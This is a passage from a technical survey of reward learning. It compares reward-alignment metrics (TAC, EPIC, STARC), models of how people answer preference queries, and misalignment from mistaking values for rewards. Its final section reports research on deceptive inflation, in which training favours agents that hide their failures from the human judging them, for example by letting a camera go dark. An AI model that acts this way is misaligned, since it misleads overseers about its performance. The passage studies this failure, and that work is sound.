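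The coefficient is practical because the person only has to supply a ranking, which can be incomplete. Multiplying the rewards by a positive number doesn't change the coefficient. Potential shaping doesn't change it either, as long as the two items in each pair share a distribution of starting states.

The coefficient assumes that the human's ranking is transitive. If she prefers *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a*, no reward function can match more than two of these three preferences, so the highest possible coefficient is 0.33. An engineer who saw only the score might spend a long time trying to fix the reward function.

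### Using the coefficient to choose and train rewards

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient on 11 people with reinforcement learning experience. The task used a four-by-four grid with food and water in the corners. The agent's goal is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry, but it can't eat while it is thirsty, and it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 at each step. Participants saw a domain expert's ranking of 12 trajectories and chose which of two reward functions fitted it better. Each participant did this with the reward functions alone, with the coefficient for each function, and with the coefficient plus a chart of the rankings.

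Participants picked the reward function that trained the better agent 65% of the time without help, 93% with the coefficient, and 95% with both the coefficient and the chart. Their average workload rating, on a scale from 1 to 7, fell from 3.19 to 1.96 with the coefficient alone. 82% of participants said that one of the two conditions with the coefficient gave the most useful information.

However, the "expert" ranking came from the task's own performance measure. The study therefore shows that the coefficient helps engineers find a reward function that fits a given ranking, but doesn't test whether real people's rankings are good enough to rely on.

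In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked eleven practitioners to set the eight weights of a reward function for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags. One of the researchers had compared 148 pairs of video clips, and participants saw 15 of these comparisons. Whenever they changed the weights, they saw the new returns for both clips in each pair. Six of them also saw the coefficient.

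Agents trained on the final reward functions of those six landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The difference is surprising because the control group could have counted the agreeing pairs themselves. With groups this small, the size of the effect is very uncertain (standard errors of 18 and 20 percentage points). Participants with the coefficient also reported a 30% lower workload, but they still adjusted the weights 44 times on average.

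The 2026 paper therefore also trains reward functions to maximize a smooth version of the coefficient, called Soft-TAC. Let *d* be the return of the preferred trajectory minus the return of the other. Soft-TAC averages tanh(α*d*) over all pairs, where α sets how sharply the score responds to *d*. A pair contributes almost 1 if the reward function clearly ranks it correctly, and almost −1 if it clearly ranks it incorrectly.

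The standard Bradley–Terry fit has its largest gradients on pairs that the reward function gets badly wrong, whereas Soft-TAC's gradients on those pairs are close to zero. If α is 1 and the preferred trajectory scores 3 lower than the other, the slope of the Bradley–Terry loss is about 0.95 and the slope of tanh is about 0.01.

Giving up on these pairs helped in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. The researchers labelled pairs of drives by lap time and fitted one weight, the reward for progress along the track. Under the Bradley–Terry fit, some misranked pairs cancelled out the rest, and the weight stopped at 0.5. With Soft-TAC, the weight reached 7.0, and agents averaged 270.7 seconds per lap instead of 277.7. With human comparisons in Lunar Lander, agents landed on the pad 70% of the time with Soft-TAC and 50% with the standard fit, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In Hopper,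 where a one-legged robot learns to hop, the two methods did about equally well, and agents trained with either one earned less than half as much as agents trained on the true reward.

Ignoring badly misranked pairs makes sense if the person compared them incorrectly. But if one of them is her only comparison involving a crash, Soft-TAC may leave it misranked.

When the answers contain no errors and α is very large, the reward functions that maximize Soft-TAC are exactly those that reproduce every comparison in the data, provided the program can represent at least one such function. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, prove a similar result for people who rate trajectories as, for example, bad, neutral or good. Neither result covers trajectories that nobody has judged.

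### The worst trajectory at the top

Suppose a reward function ranks 100 trajectories as a person does, except that it moves her worst one to the top. Of the 4,950 pairs, only the 99 that include this trajectory are now in the wrong order. The coefficient is

$$\frac{4851 - 99}{4950} = 0.96$$

An agent that can produce any of the 100 trajectories will produce the worst one every time.

Another reward function might keep her favourite at the top but reverse the order of the other 99. Its coefficient is −0.96, but the agent still produces her favourite. An engineer choosing between these two reward functions by their coefficients would pick the disastrous one.

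Moving the worst of *n* trajectories to the top gives a coefficient of 1 − 4/*n*, so the same mistake lowers the coefficient less on a longer list. The coefficient is 0.67 with 12 trajectories and 0.997 with 1,200. But a short list may leave out the misplaced trajectory. Muslimani and colleagues found that, in their grid world, coefficients from 12 trajectories correlated highly with those from 1,200. If only one of the 1,200 is out of place, though, a random sample of 12 will include it 1% of the time. Muslimani and colleagues recommend choosing trajectories that show different kinds of behaviour, which helps with the kinds of failure that the engineer's samples happen to include.

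The coefficient measures something useful, since a reward function that ranks the other 99 backwards will guide an agent badly until the agent can produce the best one. Muslimani and colleagues designed the coefficient partly for agents whose performance matters while they learn. It is much worse at predicting what a fully trained agent will do.

One possible fix is to give more weight to pairs near the top of the agent's ranking. If each pair has a weight of 1/*k*, where *k* is the position of the item that the reward function ranks higher, the coefficient for the reward function that ranks the worst trajectory first falls from 0.96 to 0.53. If only pairs that include the top item count, it falls to −1, and the coefficient for the reward function that reverses the other 99 trajectories is 1. But the coefficient then only tests whether the person and the agent have the same favourite.

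Weights could instead reflect how much the person cares about each difference, so that ranking a crash too high lowers the agreement score more than swapping two similar routes. A ranking of trajectories doesn't contain this information, so she would also have to compare gambles over trajectories. No weighting scheme can account for trajectories that aren't on the list.

### Distances between reward functions

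If the person's reward function is known, one can compare it with the agent's directly. But *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that subtracting one from the other doesn't work. Doubling every reward changes the numbers a lot without changing the ordering. Two reward functions with tiny values and opposite signs are numerically close but order everything in opposite ways. A useful distance has to remove the differences that don't affect the ordering before it measures the rest.

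For the three car journeys, this only requires subtracting the average return and then rescaling. The Pearson distance does both:

$$d = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

Here ρ is the correlation between the two sets of returns. The distance is 0 when the returns differ only by scaling and a constant, about 0.71 when they are uncorrelated, and 1 when they are exactly opposed.

Suppose the person's returns are 10, 0 and −100 for success, idle and crash, and the agent's are 10, 0 and −50. The correlation is about 0.997, so the distance is 0.037. The two disagree about whether the car should set off on the icy road, but the person loses only 1 if it does, while her best and worst outcomes differ by 110.

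A small distance limits her loss on every other road too. Let *p* and *q* list the chances of the three journeys under two policies. Let *h* and *a* be her returns and the agent's, each shifted to average zero and scaled to length 1. If the agent's reward ranks *q* at least as high as *p*, then (*p* − *q*)·*a* is zero or negative, and so

$$(p-q)\cdot h \;\le\; (p-q)\cdot(h-a) \;\le\; \sqrt{2}\times 2d$$

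The last step holds because *p* − *q* has length at most √2 and *h* − *a* has length 2*d*. On her original scale, the limit is about 9.0. The worst case is a road with a crash risk of 1 in 6, where the agent is indifferent between setting off and staying parked. If the car sets off there, she loses 8.3, so the limit is quite tight.

Even when the distance is large, the loss can be small in some situations. Returns of 10, −50 and 0, which rank crashing above staying parked, are 0.80 away from hers, but she loses nothing on a clear road because the car completes the drive.

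Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, extend the Pearson distance to rewards on single steps. They call their measure Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). It first replaces each reward with

$$R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

where *S* and *S*′ are random states and *A* is a random action. This removes potential shaping, because the first term in the brackets includes the loss on leaving *s*′, which cancels the bonus for entering it. EPIC then takes the Pearson distance between the adjusted rewards over a chosen distribution of steps, called the coverage distribution.

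In one grid example, two reward functions share a best policy on a dry floor, but on a slippery floor only one makes a detour away from a cliff worthwhile. Watching agents trained on the dry floor wouldn't reveal this difference, but the EPIC distance between the two functions, 0.27, does.

EPIC's adjustment pairs states at random, so it may use the reward for an unrealistic step, such as one from home straight to the office. A learned reward function has not been trained on such steps, and its output for them may be wildly inaccurate. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) makes this criticism and proposes the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), which uses the environment's transition function to choose more realistic steps for the adjustment.

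Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC), from Skalse and colleagues, also removes redistribution over next states, which EPIC and DARD do not. One version replaces each reward with

$$\mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') - V(s) + \gamma V(S')\big]$$

where *S*′ is a random next state after action *a*, and *V* is the expected return from each state under some fixed policy. It then divides by the size of the adjusted reward function and measures how far apart the results are. A STARC distance is zero exactly when the two rewards order all policies the same way in that environment.

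Skalse and colleagues prove an upper and a lower bound on regret. With *H* for the person's expected return and *A* for the agent's, as before, there is a constant *U* such that, whenever *A*(*y*) ≥ *A*(*x*),

$$H(x) - H(y) \;\le\; U \cdot \big(\max H - \min H\big)\cdot d$$

The lower bound has the same form with a smaller constant. It guarantees that for some such pair of policies the person loses at least that much. Any two distances with both bounds are equal up to constant factors, so there is little room for a fundamentally better measure of this kind.

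| Measure | Differences it ignores | Bound on the person's regret |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Alignment Coefficient | Scaling, and shaping if starting states match | None |
| EPIC | Scaling and shaping | Upper, if the coverage distribution is broad enough |
| DARD | Scaling and shaping | None in the original paper |
| STARC | Scaling, shaping and redistribution | Upper and lower, in one environment |

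EPIC's upper bound uses the size of the person's rewards instead of the range of her expected returns. This matters if the coverage distribution includes impossible steps. For example, two reward functions might both give a very large reward for jumping from home to the office, but disagree about every step a car can take. The shared reward for the jump dominates the correlation, so the EPIC distance is close to zero, even though the two may rank all achievable policies in opposite orders.

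EPIC's bound also covers environments the engineer has never seen, while STARC's guarantees hold for a particular environment. As Gleave and colleagues note, no distance can give a lower bound on regret that holds in every environment, because in some environments the agent's actions make no difference and regret is always zero.

Skalse and colleagues compared the measures on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. A STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.782 for DARD and 0.778 for EPIC. These distances are harder to estimate in continuous environments. In a simulated task with a robot arm, the estimated STARC distance between a reward function and a shaped copy of it was about 0.90, although the true distance is 0. The estimates still put the five test rewards in the expected order.

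Interpreting a middling distance is also difficult. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) uses a STARC distance that runs from 0 for the same ordering to 1 for the opposite ordering, and notes that almost all reward functions are close to the value for unrelated rewards. (It gives that value as 0.5, but by its own formula, rewards at right angles are about 0.71 apart.)

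All three distances compare two reward functions, one of which must be the person's. In a benchmark, researchers can supply it because they wrote the true reward themselves. For three journeys, a ranking and one break-even answer are enough to work out the person's reward function. In a realistic task, the engineer can't supply it because they are still trying to learn it.

Gleave and colleagues suggest measuring the distances between several learned reward functions and trusting the largest cluster, since different methods are more likely to agree on something correct. But reward functions trained on the same answers can share mistakes. For example, if the person was never shown a crash, all the reward functions may assign crashes the wrong reward.

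### When a small error permits a large loss

Gleave and colleagues built a reward function called Mirage to defeat distances of this kind. In a simple maze, an agent has to move around a wall to reach a goal. Mirage equals the true reward almost everywhere but gives more reward near a spot on the wrong side of the maze than at the goal.

When the coverage distribution came from random movements, Mirage's EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.017, about a quarter of the 0.069 for a reward function learned from preference comparisons. Yet agents trained on Mirage got an average true return of −30.4, while those trained on the learned reward got −5.57, close to the −5.19 of agents trained on the true reward. Mirage's distance was small because random movements rarely reach the misleading spot, whereas agents trained on Mirage go directly to it. Its distance rose to 0.397 when the coverage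 distribution combined random and expert behaviour.

The same thing happens with average error on training data. Suppose 10,000 journeys include one that cuts across a school playing field. The person's return for that journey is −50, but the fitted reward gives it 11. The fitted reward is correct about the other 9,999, the best of which return 10, so its average error is 61/10,000 = 0.0061. But an agent that maximizes this reward will cross the playing field whenever it can, and each time the person's return will be 60 lower than for the best other journey.

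The loss can't be arbitrarily large if every possible journey appears in the data. Let δ be the average size of the error, and let *m* be the share of the data taken up by the rarest journey. Because the agent's reward gives the chosen journey at least as high a return as the person's best one,

$$H(\text{best}) - H(\text{chosen}) \;\le\; \big[H(\text{best}) - A(\text{best})\big] + \big[A(\text{chosen}) - H(\text{chosen})\big] \;\le\; \frac{\delta}{m}$$

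In the example, the limit is 0.0061 × 10,000 = 61, just above the actual loss of 60. The rarer a journey is, the smaller the average error must be to rule out a disaster.

EPIC's bound depends on coverage in a similar way. Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret of the agent's best policy is at most

$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R\rVert}{1-\gamma}\; d_{\text{EPIC}}$$

where ‖*R*‖ is the size of the person's reward function. *K* is a number large enough that neither the person's best policy nor the agent's ever makes a step more than *K* times as probable as it is in the coverage distribution. With 100 states, four actions and uniform coverage, *K* can be as high as 40,000. If γ is 0.99, the distance is then multiplied by 64 million. A distance of 0.01 guarantees nothing useful, even though distances of that order often predict good performance in practice.

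In another experiment in the maze, an inverse reinforcement learning method trained a reward function and a policy together, and the policy earned a true return of −5.43. A new agent trained from scratch on the finished reward function earned −27.3. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the reward function was accurate for the steps the original policy took but not for those the new agent tried.

An engineer can also limit the loss by preventing the trained policy from making any journey more than *k* times as probable as it is in the data. The policy's expected return under the agent's reward then differs from its expected return under the person's by at most *k*δ, and the person loses at most 2*k*δ compared with any other policy that obeys the same limit. If *k* is 10, this second bound is about 0.12, because the car can cross the playing field at most once in 1,000 journeys. But the limit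 applies equally to excellent journeys that are rare in the data.

### How close is close enough

How closely a reward must match also depends on what the agent can do. A slow learner may never discover the misleading spot in the maze. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study the opposite extreme, an agent that knows its environment completely and maximizes an imperfect reward, or proxy, over outcomes. They ask how much information about the designer's true reward the proxy must contain to avoid a catastrophe.

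The definition of catastrophe uses two baselines. A robot controlled by a policy chosen without any knowledge, such as an untrained neural network, will probably fall over and do little harm. An extremely capable agent that maximizes an arbitrary reward will rearrange the world to suit that reward, which is much worse. An outcome is catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold set between the values of these two outcomes.

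The theorem states that a proxy whose expected value reaches a threshold *v* must carry at least

$$\frac{1}{p}\left[v\log_2\frac{v}{u} + (1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-u}\right]$$

bits of information about the true reward. Here *u* is slightly above the value of maximizing an arbitrary reward. To find *p*, take each outcome's highest achievable probability, average it over the possible environments, and use the figure for the most achievable outcome. If *v* is 0.5 and *u* is 0.001, the bracket is about 4 bits. If *p* is one in a million, the proxy needs about 4 million bits.

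A comparison between two options provides at most one bit. At four seconds each, 4 million comparisons would take about 4,400 hours, which a large company could pay for. If *p* is one in a billion, the required comparisons would take 4.4 million hours. Marklund and colleagues think the requirement is far greater still for an agent that maintains a company's software, because specifying even one outcome might take terabytes. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on quantities that nobody has measured.

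It also depends on the strong assumption that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Real preferences aren't like this, since a person who dislikes a crash on Monday will dislike one on Tuesday. Marklund and colleagues prove a second version in which outcomes form groups with the same value, and *p* becomes the chance of achieving some outcome in a group. They argue that *p* would still be tiny, because similar outcomes tend to be achievable in the same environments. This is plausible for narrow groups, but a broad group such as "the car stays parked and nobody is hurt" contains an outcome that is achievable in almost any environment. If a few broad groups capture most of what the person cares about, the bound is much less demanding.

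Marklund and colleagues also prove that a poor proxy can be useful if the agent doesn't pursue it too hard. They add a penalty for moving away from the best uninformed policies, much like the penalty for moving away from the starting model in language-model training. If some of those uninformed policies can turn out better than others, some combination of proxy and penalty strength gives a better expected result than using no information, however little information the designer can supply. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find that proxy or penalty strength from a person's answers.

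## From a person's answers to a person's ordering

Suppose a person watches two clips of a car and picks the one in which it brakes hard. She may like slow driving, or she may have thought a child was about to run into the road. She has compared only two clips, but the ordering that the agent should match ranks journeys, gambles and policies. To infer that ordering from her answers, a program needs a model of answering, which is a rule that gives the probability of each answer for any ordering she might have. The program then looks for the ordering that makes her actual answers most probable. If the rule is wrong, the program can fit every answer and still infer an ordering that isn't hers.

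If the person has a definite ordering and a reward function represents it, the problem is to measure that ordering from her answers. Whether people's answers reflect anything so definite is a separate question.

### Order without strength

If she never makes a mistake, her answers about the three car journeys give only their order. That order is the same whether a crash has a return of −50 or −100, so it doesn't determine whether the car should set off on the icy road.

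Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) prove in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that if a person compares only outcomes, even unlimited error-free answers can fail to show which action is best. In their example, a safe action always gives a reward of 0, and a risky action gives a positive reward half the time and −10 the other half. If the positive reward is 11, the risky action averages 0.5 and is the better choice, but if it is 9, the risky action averages −0.5 and the safe action is better. The person's answers are the same in both cases, because they rank the positive reward first, 0 second and −10 last.

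An engineer can ask about gambles instead. One break-even question was enough for the car, but this method gets harder as the options get longer. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) consider preferences over gambles on endless trajectories and point out that such trajectories contain far too much data for anyone to compare.

The Bradley–Terry model estimates the strength of a preference from how often the person makes mistakes. This works for small gaps, since a few hundred comparisons would distinguish a gap of 0.5 from a gap of 1. But a gap of 50 predicts one mistake in about 5 × 10²¹ comparisons, and a gap of 100 predicts even fewer. At four seconds per comparison, the person would have to answer for tens of thousands of times the age of the universe to make one mistake. The two crash returns that imply different choices about the icy road therefore predict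 the same data.

A large gap in value between two outcomes can be measured in small steps if there are enough outcomes in between. A person might compare no damage with a scratch, a scratch with a dent, a dent with a broken headlight, and so on up to a wreck. Under the model, the small gaps add up to the large one. But this works only if her rate of mistakes reflects how much she cares about each difference, and it may instead reflect how easy the difference is to see.

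### Asking how much

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, make this objection with two pairs of responses from a language model. In one pair, the responses differ only by an obvious spelling mistake. In the other, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous advice. People would choose correctly almost every time in both pairs, so the Bradley–Terry model treats the two improvements as equally important. Preference datasets also usually contain only one comparison of any given pair, which doesn't reveal a rate of mistakes. (A reward network can pool similar pairs, so the information isn't entirely missing, but pooling doesn't help if the mistakes measure the wrong thing.)

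Whitfill and Slocum also prove that no training method can always find the best model from comparisons that record only which response is better. Suppose one model gives the better response to a medical question, and another gives the better response to a question about style. Two developers agree on which responses are better, but one cares more about medicine and the other cares more about style. Their data are identical, so any method picks the same model for both developers, and that model is wrong for one of them.

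This is the same problem as on the icy road, with a mixture of prompts in place of chance. The theorem shows that collecting more of the usual answers won't help if those answers are free of error. It doesn't cover data with informative mistakes, or questions in which a developer compares whole models.

Their solution is to ask people how much they would pay to replace one response with the other. Suppose the person in the car example would pay $10 to turn a parked car into a completed drive and $190 to turn a crash into a parked car. Her returns are then 10, 0 and −190, which gives a break-even risk of 5% without any question about risk. This assumes that $190 is worth exactly 19 times as much to her as $10. Whitfill and Slocum prove that, under that assumption, enough such answers always identify the best available model.

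They collected more than 25,000 such amounts from five people, who reported that giving an amount took 6–10% longer than choosing the better response. The amounts did not follow the logistic distribution that Whitfill and Slocum say the Bradley–Terry model implies. This is weak evidence against the model, because it describes repeated choices between the same two options, not how gaps vary from pair to pair.

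Whitfill and Slocum's first experiment is more convincing because it measured preferences between whole models. The two models differed on only three prompts, so people could say which model they preferred overall. The experiment compared ordinary DPO with a version that fits the amounts. Over 401 cases, the new version favoured the model that the person preferred (or liked equally) 90% of the time, compared with 83% for ordinary DPO. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the new version did so 92% of the time and ordinary DPO 33%.

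The results of full training runs were more mixed. On held-out pairs, the two methods produced the preferred response about equally often (51.6% with amounts and 51.1% without). Weighting each pair by its amount gave 56.7% and 52.8%. The version with amounts did worse on pairs that differed mainly in style, as one would expect if it concentrates on more important differences. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares responses with GPT-4's, it won 5.9% of the time and ordinary DPO won 3.8%. These win rates are low, the model had 7 billion parameters, and nobody actually paid the amounts. Still, the first experiment gives good reason to think the amounts contain information that simple choices leave out.

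### Partial return and regret

So far the options have been complete journeys or responses. In the training loop, however, people usually compare short segments, and a segment stops before its consequences are over. The usual assumption is that people judge only the rewards within it. For segments σ₁ and σ₂, this partial-return model is

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \text{logistic}\Big(\sum_{\sigma_1} r - \sum_{\sigma_2} r\Big), \qquad \text{logistic}(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

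A robot receives −1 for every move until it reaches its goal. In one segment, it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other, two steps away. Both have a partial return of −2, so the model predicts that people will choose between them at random. Most people would surely prefer the first.

Knox and colleagues propose that people judge the decisions in a segment. Let *V*\*(*s*) be the best expected return from state *s*, as before, and let *Q*\*(*s*, *a*) be the expected return from taking action *a* in *s* and acting optimally afterwards. The regret of a segment is the total that its actions give up:

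$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big]$$

The probability of choosing σ₁ is then

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \text{logistic}\big(\text{regret}(\sigma_2) - \text{regret}(\sigma_1)\big)$$

The two steps towards the goal have a regret of 0. The two steps away have a regret of 4, because the robot has wasted two moves and needs two more to undo them. The model predicts that people will choose the first segment about 98% of the time.

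The models can also disagree about which segment is better. In one of Knox and colleagues' examples, a car speeds towards a brick wall, but the clip ends before it hits. In the other clip, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape. The first car has lost nothing yet, so it has the higher partial return. The second has done about as well as it could from where it started, so it has the lower regret. For complete journeys from the same start, with no chance involved, the two models make identical predictions.

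Knox and colleagues call a model of how a person answers identifiable if unlimited answers generated by it always determine the set of optimal policies. They prove that the regret model is identifiable, even when the answers contain no mistakes. Under this model, the segments that no other segment beats are exactly those with zero regret, which contain only optimal actions. The answers therefore show which actions are best in every state. This guarantees that the agent's preferences and the person's have the same best policies, but not that they order all policies the same way.

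The partial-return model is not identifiable in general, even when people make mistakes. If the program adds the same constant to the reward for every step, the totals of two equally long segments rise by the same amount, so the predicted answers stay the same. But adding 2 to the robot's reward turns −1 per move into +1, which makes avoiding the goal forever the best policy. Researchers often avoid this problem by giving every episode the same length. Separately, when segments have only one step, as in much language-model training, the discount factor has no effect on the answers, so it can't be inferred from them.

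The regret model makes the strong assumption that a person judges each clip as a gamble and ignores how it turned out. On the icy road with a crash return of −50, setting off has an expected return 4 higher than staying parked, so it is the right decision even if the car crashes. The model therefore predicts that someone with these returns will prefer a clip of the crash to a clip of the parked car about 98% of the time. Her answers reveal her attitude to risk because she is assumed to judge the gamble itself.

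Few people would answer like that. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and how the question is asked. But if people judge outcomes, error-free answers about clips again reveal only the order of their preferences, not how strong they are.

### What people did in the delivery task

Knox and colleagues compared the models on real answers from people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The task involved a delivery van on a ten-by-ten grid. The van earned $50 for reaching its destination and lost $50 for hitting a sheep. Each move cost $1 or $2 depending on the road surface, with small gains for coins and losses for roadblocks. Participants learned these amounts, drove the van themselves and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips of the van. After removing people who had misunderstood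 the task, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 people.

Each model's score is its average log loss, which is lower when the model gives more probability to the actual answers. Random guessing scores 0.69, the partial-return model 0.62 and the regret model 0.57. These scores correspond to typical probabilities (geometric means) of 50%, 54% and 57% for the person's answer. The regret model is better, but both models leave most of the variation in the answers unexplained.

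In a second test, among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the segment that improved the van's prospects more, with a correlation of at least 0.3. This is good evidence that people consider more than the rewards within a segment. Reward functions learned with the regret model also tended to produce better policies.

The task involved no randomness, so it didn't test the prediction about the icy road. Because the researchers gave participants a reward function to apply, they could check the learned rewards against a known answer. But the study only shows how people express an assigned ordering, which may differ from how they express their own.

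### When a program mistakes advantage for reward

If people judge regret, what does a program learn when it assumes partial return? Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, answer this question. The program looks for a function of single steps whose totals predict the answers. The function that does this is the optimal advantage:

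$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

The advantage is zero for the best action in each state and negative for every other action. For the robot, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step away has an advantage of −2. The program then uses this advantage function as the agent's reward.

If the learned advantage function is exact, mistaking it for the reward doesn't change which policies are best. The highest possible total is zero, and the agent gets it by choosing the best action in every state. The whole ordering of policies in that environment is also preserved, because applying potential shaping to the true reward, with *V*\* as the potential, and averaging over next states gives the exact advantage. This may explain why the partial-return model often works well in practice despite describing people poorly.

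However, a learned advantage is never exact, and comparisons of equally long segments don't determine what constant has been added to every advantage. Suppose the program learns the robot's advantages with 3 added to each. A step towards the goal now earns 3 and a step away earns 1, so the robot can collect 4 for every step back and forth and never arrive. A constant of −5 favours ending early instead. A car with 20 steps left to drive would get a total of −100 for finishing. If the person's returns are 10 for arriving and −50 for crashing, crashing immediately has an advantage of −60, or −65 with the constant added, so the car crashes because −65 is higher than −100.

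Knox and colleagues find that such errors matter only if the highest learned advantage in some state differs from zero. The effect then depends on how much the agent can collect by going round a loop. They recommend skipping the second round of training and taking the action with the highest learned advantage in each state. Adding a constant doesn't change which action that is.

Even an exact advantage function depends on the environment in which the person gave her answers. If a new bridge halves the length of the robot's route but lies in the opposite direction, the bridge route is better under her reward of −1 per move. But the old advantages are still negative for every step towards the bridge, so the robot keeps to the old route. The advantage function therefore matches her ordering of policies in the original environment but not in all environments.

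Developers of language models usually fit a score to people's comparisons of single replies, then train the model to maximize the score of each reply on its own. Knox and colleagues think this score is better interpreted as an advantage than as a reward. Training this way would ignore the rest of the conversation if the score were a reward, but if it is an advantage, the person has already taken the rest of the conversation into account when comparing replies.

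### Judging by an imagined future

The regret model assumes that people know the best way to continue from every state. In many tasks they don't, which is partly why they want an agent. Marklund and Van Roy give an example in which a robot has to reach a treasure quickly. In one segment, the robot takes a single step off the left edge of a grid. In the other, it takes two steps that seem to bring it closer to the treasure. Someone who believes that the left edge leads round to the right side might prefer the first segment. If the edge is actually a dead end, a program that assumes she knows this will infer that she likes the left edge for its own sake.

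They propose scoring a segment by its bootstrapped return, which adds the person's own estimate *V* of what will follow the last state:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_T)$$

The program fits *r* and *V* together, and *V* doesn't have to be accurate. The mistake about the edge goes into *V*, so *r* can still represent her wish to reach the treasure.

Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation works under two axioms. The first is that a reward function represents her ordering of gambles over endless trajectories. The second is that she judges a segment by imagining how it will continue. The segment and its imagined future form a gamble, and she prefers one segment to another exactly when she prefers its gamble to the other's. The long-run averages in her imagined future must not depend on the starting point. Under these conditions, some pair (*r*, *V*) reproduces all her preferences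 between segments, and in every such pair, *r* reproduces her ordering of the gambles.

Error-free comparisons can reveal this much because the theorem uses her preferences between segments of every finite length. Her preferences between long segments can show how she weighs one crash against many arrivals. A real dataset of two-second clips provides much less information.

The model also works when people answer in some other ways. For example, if they judge only partial return, the program can set *V* to zero and still find an aligned reward. But when people look ahead and the program assumes that they don't, it generally learns the wrong reward.

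### Means and ends

In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) study how bad this mistake can be. In their example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, and her choice is the same whether her reason is health or taste. An assistant should look for healthier ice cream in the first case and cook more vegetables in the second.

Their main example has a goal that the agent can reach only through an unpleasant intermediate state. Suppose the person's reward is 200 for the goal and −1 for the intermediate state. After each visit to the goal, the agent must spend about 98 steps in an ordinary state with reward 0. A full cycle takes about 100 steps and earns 199, or about 2 per step. Now suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives 10 for the intermediate state, because people were pleased to see the agent there. Under the learned reward,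 cycling earns about 2.1 per step, but staying in the intermediate state earns 10. The agent therefore stays there forever and gets −1 per step under the person's reward, which is the worst possible result.

Marklund and colleagues also show how ordinary reward learning can produce this mistake. If people compare single steps that begin in the same state and judge each by its bootstrapped return, the reward for the starting state cancels out, so their answers depend only on how promising the next states look. A program that scores states then learns a reward equal to *V* plus a constant. In the example, this leads to the worst policy even when the goal's reward is modest. With longer segments, the program learns a mixture of reward and value.

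This is compatible with the result that an advantage mistaken for a reward can be harmless. An advantage scores actions, so the agent gains nothing by remaining in a promising state when it should move on. A value used as a reward, however, rewards the agent at every step it stays there. A program that scores only the states an agent reaches is therefore riskier than one that scores its actions, at least if people look ahead when they answer.

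The example is extreme by design. It requires a valuable goal that the agent can rarely visit and an intermediate state where it can wait for any length of time. Marklund and colleagues expect similar failures in more complicated environments but leave a general theorem to future work.

### Who will be driving?

What happens after a segment also depends on the agent. Suppose a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. Arriving by the short road is worth 10, arriving by the long road is worth 8, and going over the cliff is worth −50. A perfect driver should take the short road, but a car that goes over the cliff 5% of the time should go inland, because its expected return on the short road is only 7. A person who assigns these values can sensibly give either answer, depending on how well she expects the car to drive after training.

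The cliff example comes from *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* by Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025). They replace the optimal policy in the regret model with the policy that the person expects the agent to follow. They then ask which expectation would lead to the best trained agent, and they bound the loss in expected return when the person's expectation differs from that one. She should assume perfect behaviour if she gives unlimited error-free answers and the agent can learn any policy, but assuming perfection is often worse when the data or the agent is limited, as their simulations confirm.

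In a human study, changing what people believed about the agent's abilities significantly changed their preferences between segments. This matters for anyone who keeps a dataset of old answers, because a person who thought the agent was clumsy may have given answers that are too cautious for its successor, even though her ordering hasn't changed.

The four models of answering score a segment in different ways:

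| Model | Score of a segment | What the model assumes about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Sum of its rewards | She ignores what comes next |
| Regret | Minus the return its actions give up | She knows the best actions |
| Bootstrapped return | Sum of its rewards plus *V* of the last state | She has some expectation, right or wrong |
| Belief-based | Sum of advantages under the policy she expects | She has a view of the agent's abilities |

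### Seeing only part of what happened

People may also misjudge the segment itself, because a camera or a log leaves something out. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, assuming that a person judges what she sees by its expected return, averaged over what might really have happened.

Suppose a clean drive is worth 10 to her and a drive with a scrape is worth 4. If the car's camera goes dark for a moment, she thinks there is a 10% chance that it missed a scrape, so she values the clip at 9.4. A car that scrapes a wall therefore gets 4 if the camera is on and 9.4 if it is dark. Training on her answers favours cars whose cameras go dark when something goes wrong. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the agent makes her overestimate its performance.

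The opposite failure is overjustification, in which the agent accepts a worse result to look better. Suppose the normal route passes through a tunnel where the camera doesn't work, and a detour worth 9.7 stays in view. A clean drive through the tunnel is really worth 10, but she values the clip at 9.4, so the car learns to take the detour. Lang and colleagues prove that any policy that results from training on such judgements and is worse than the best policy must show at least one of these failures when compared with it.

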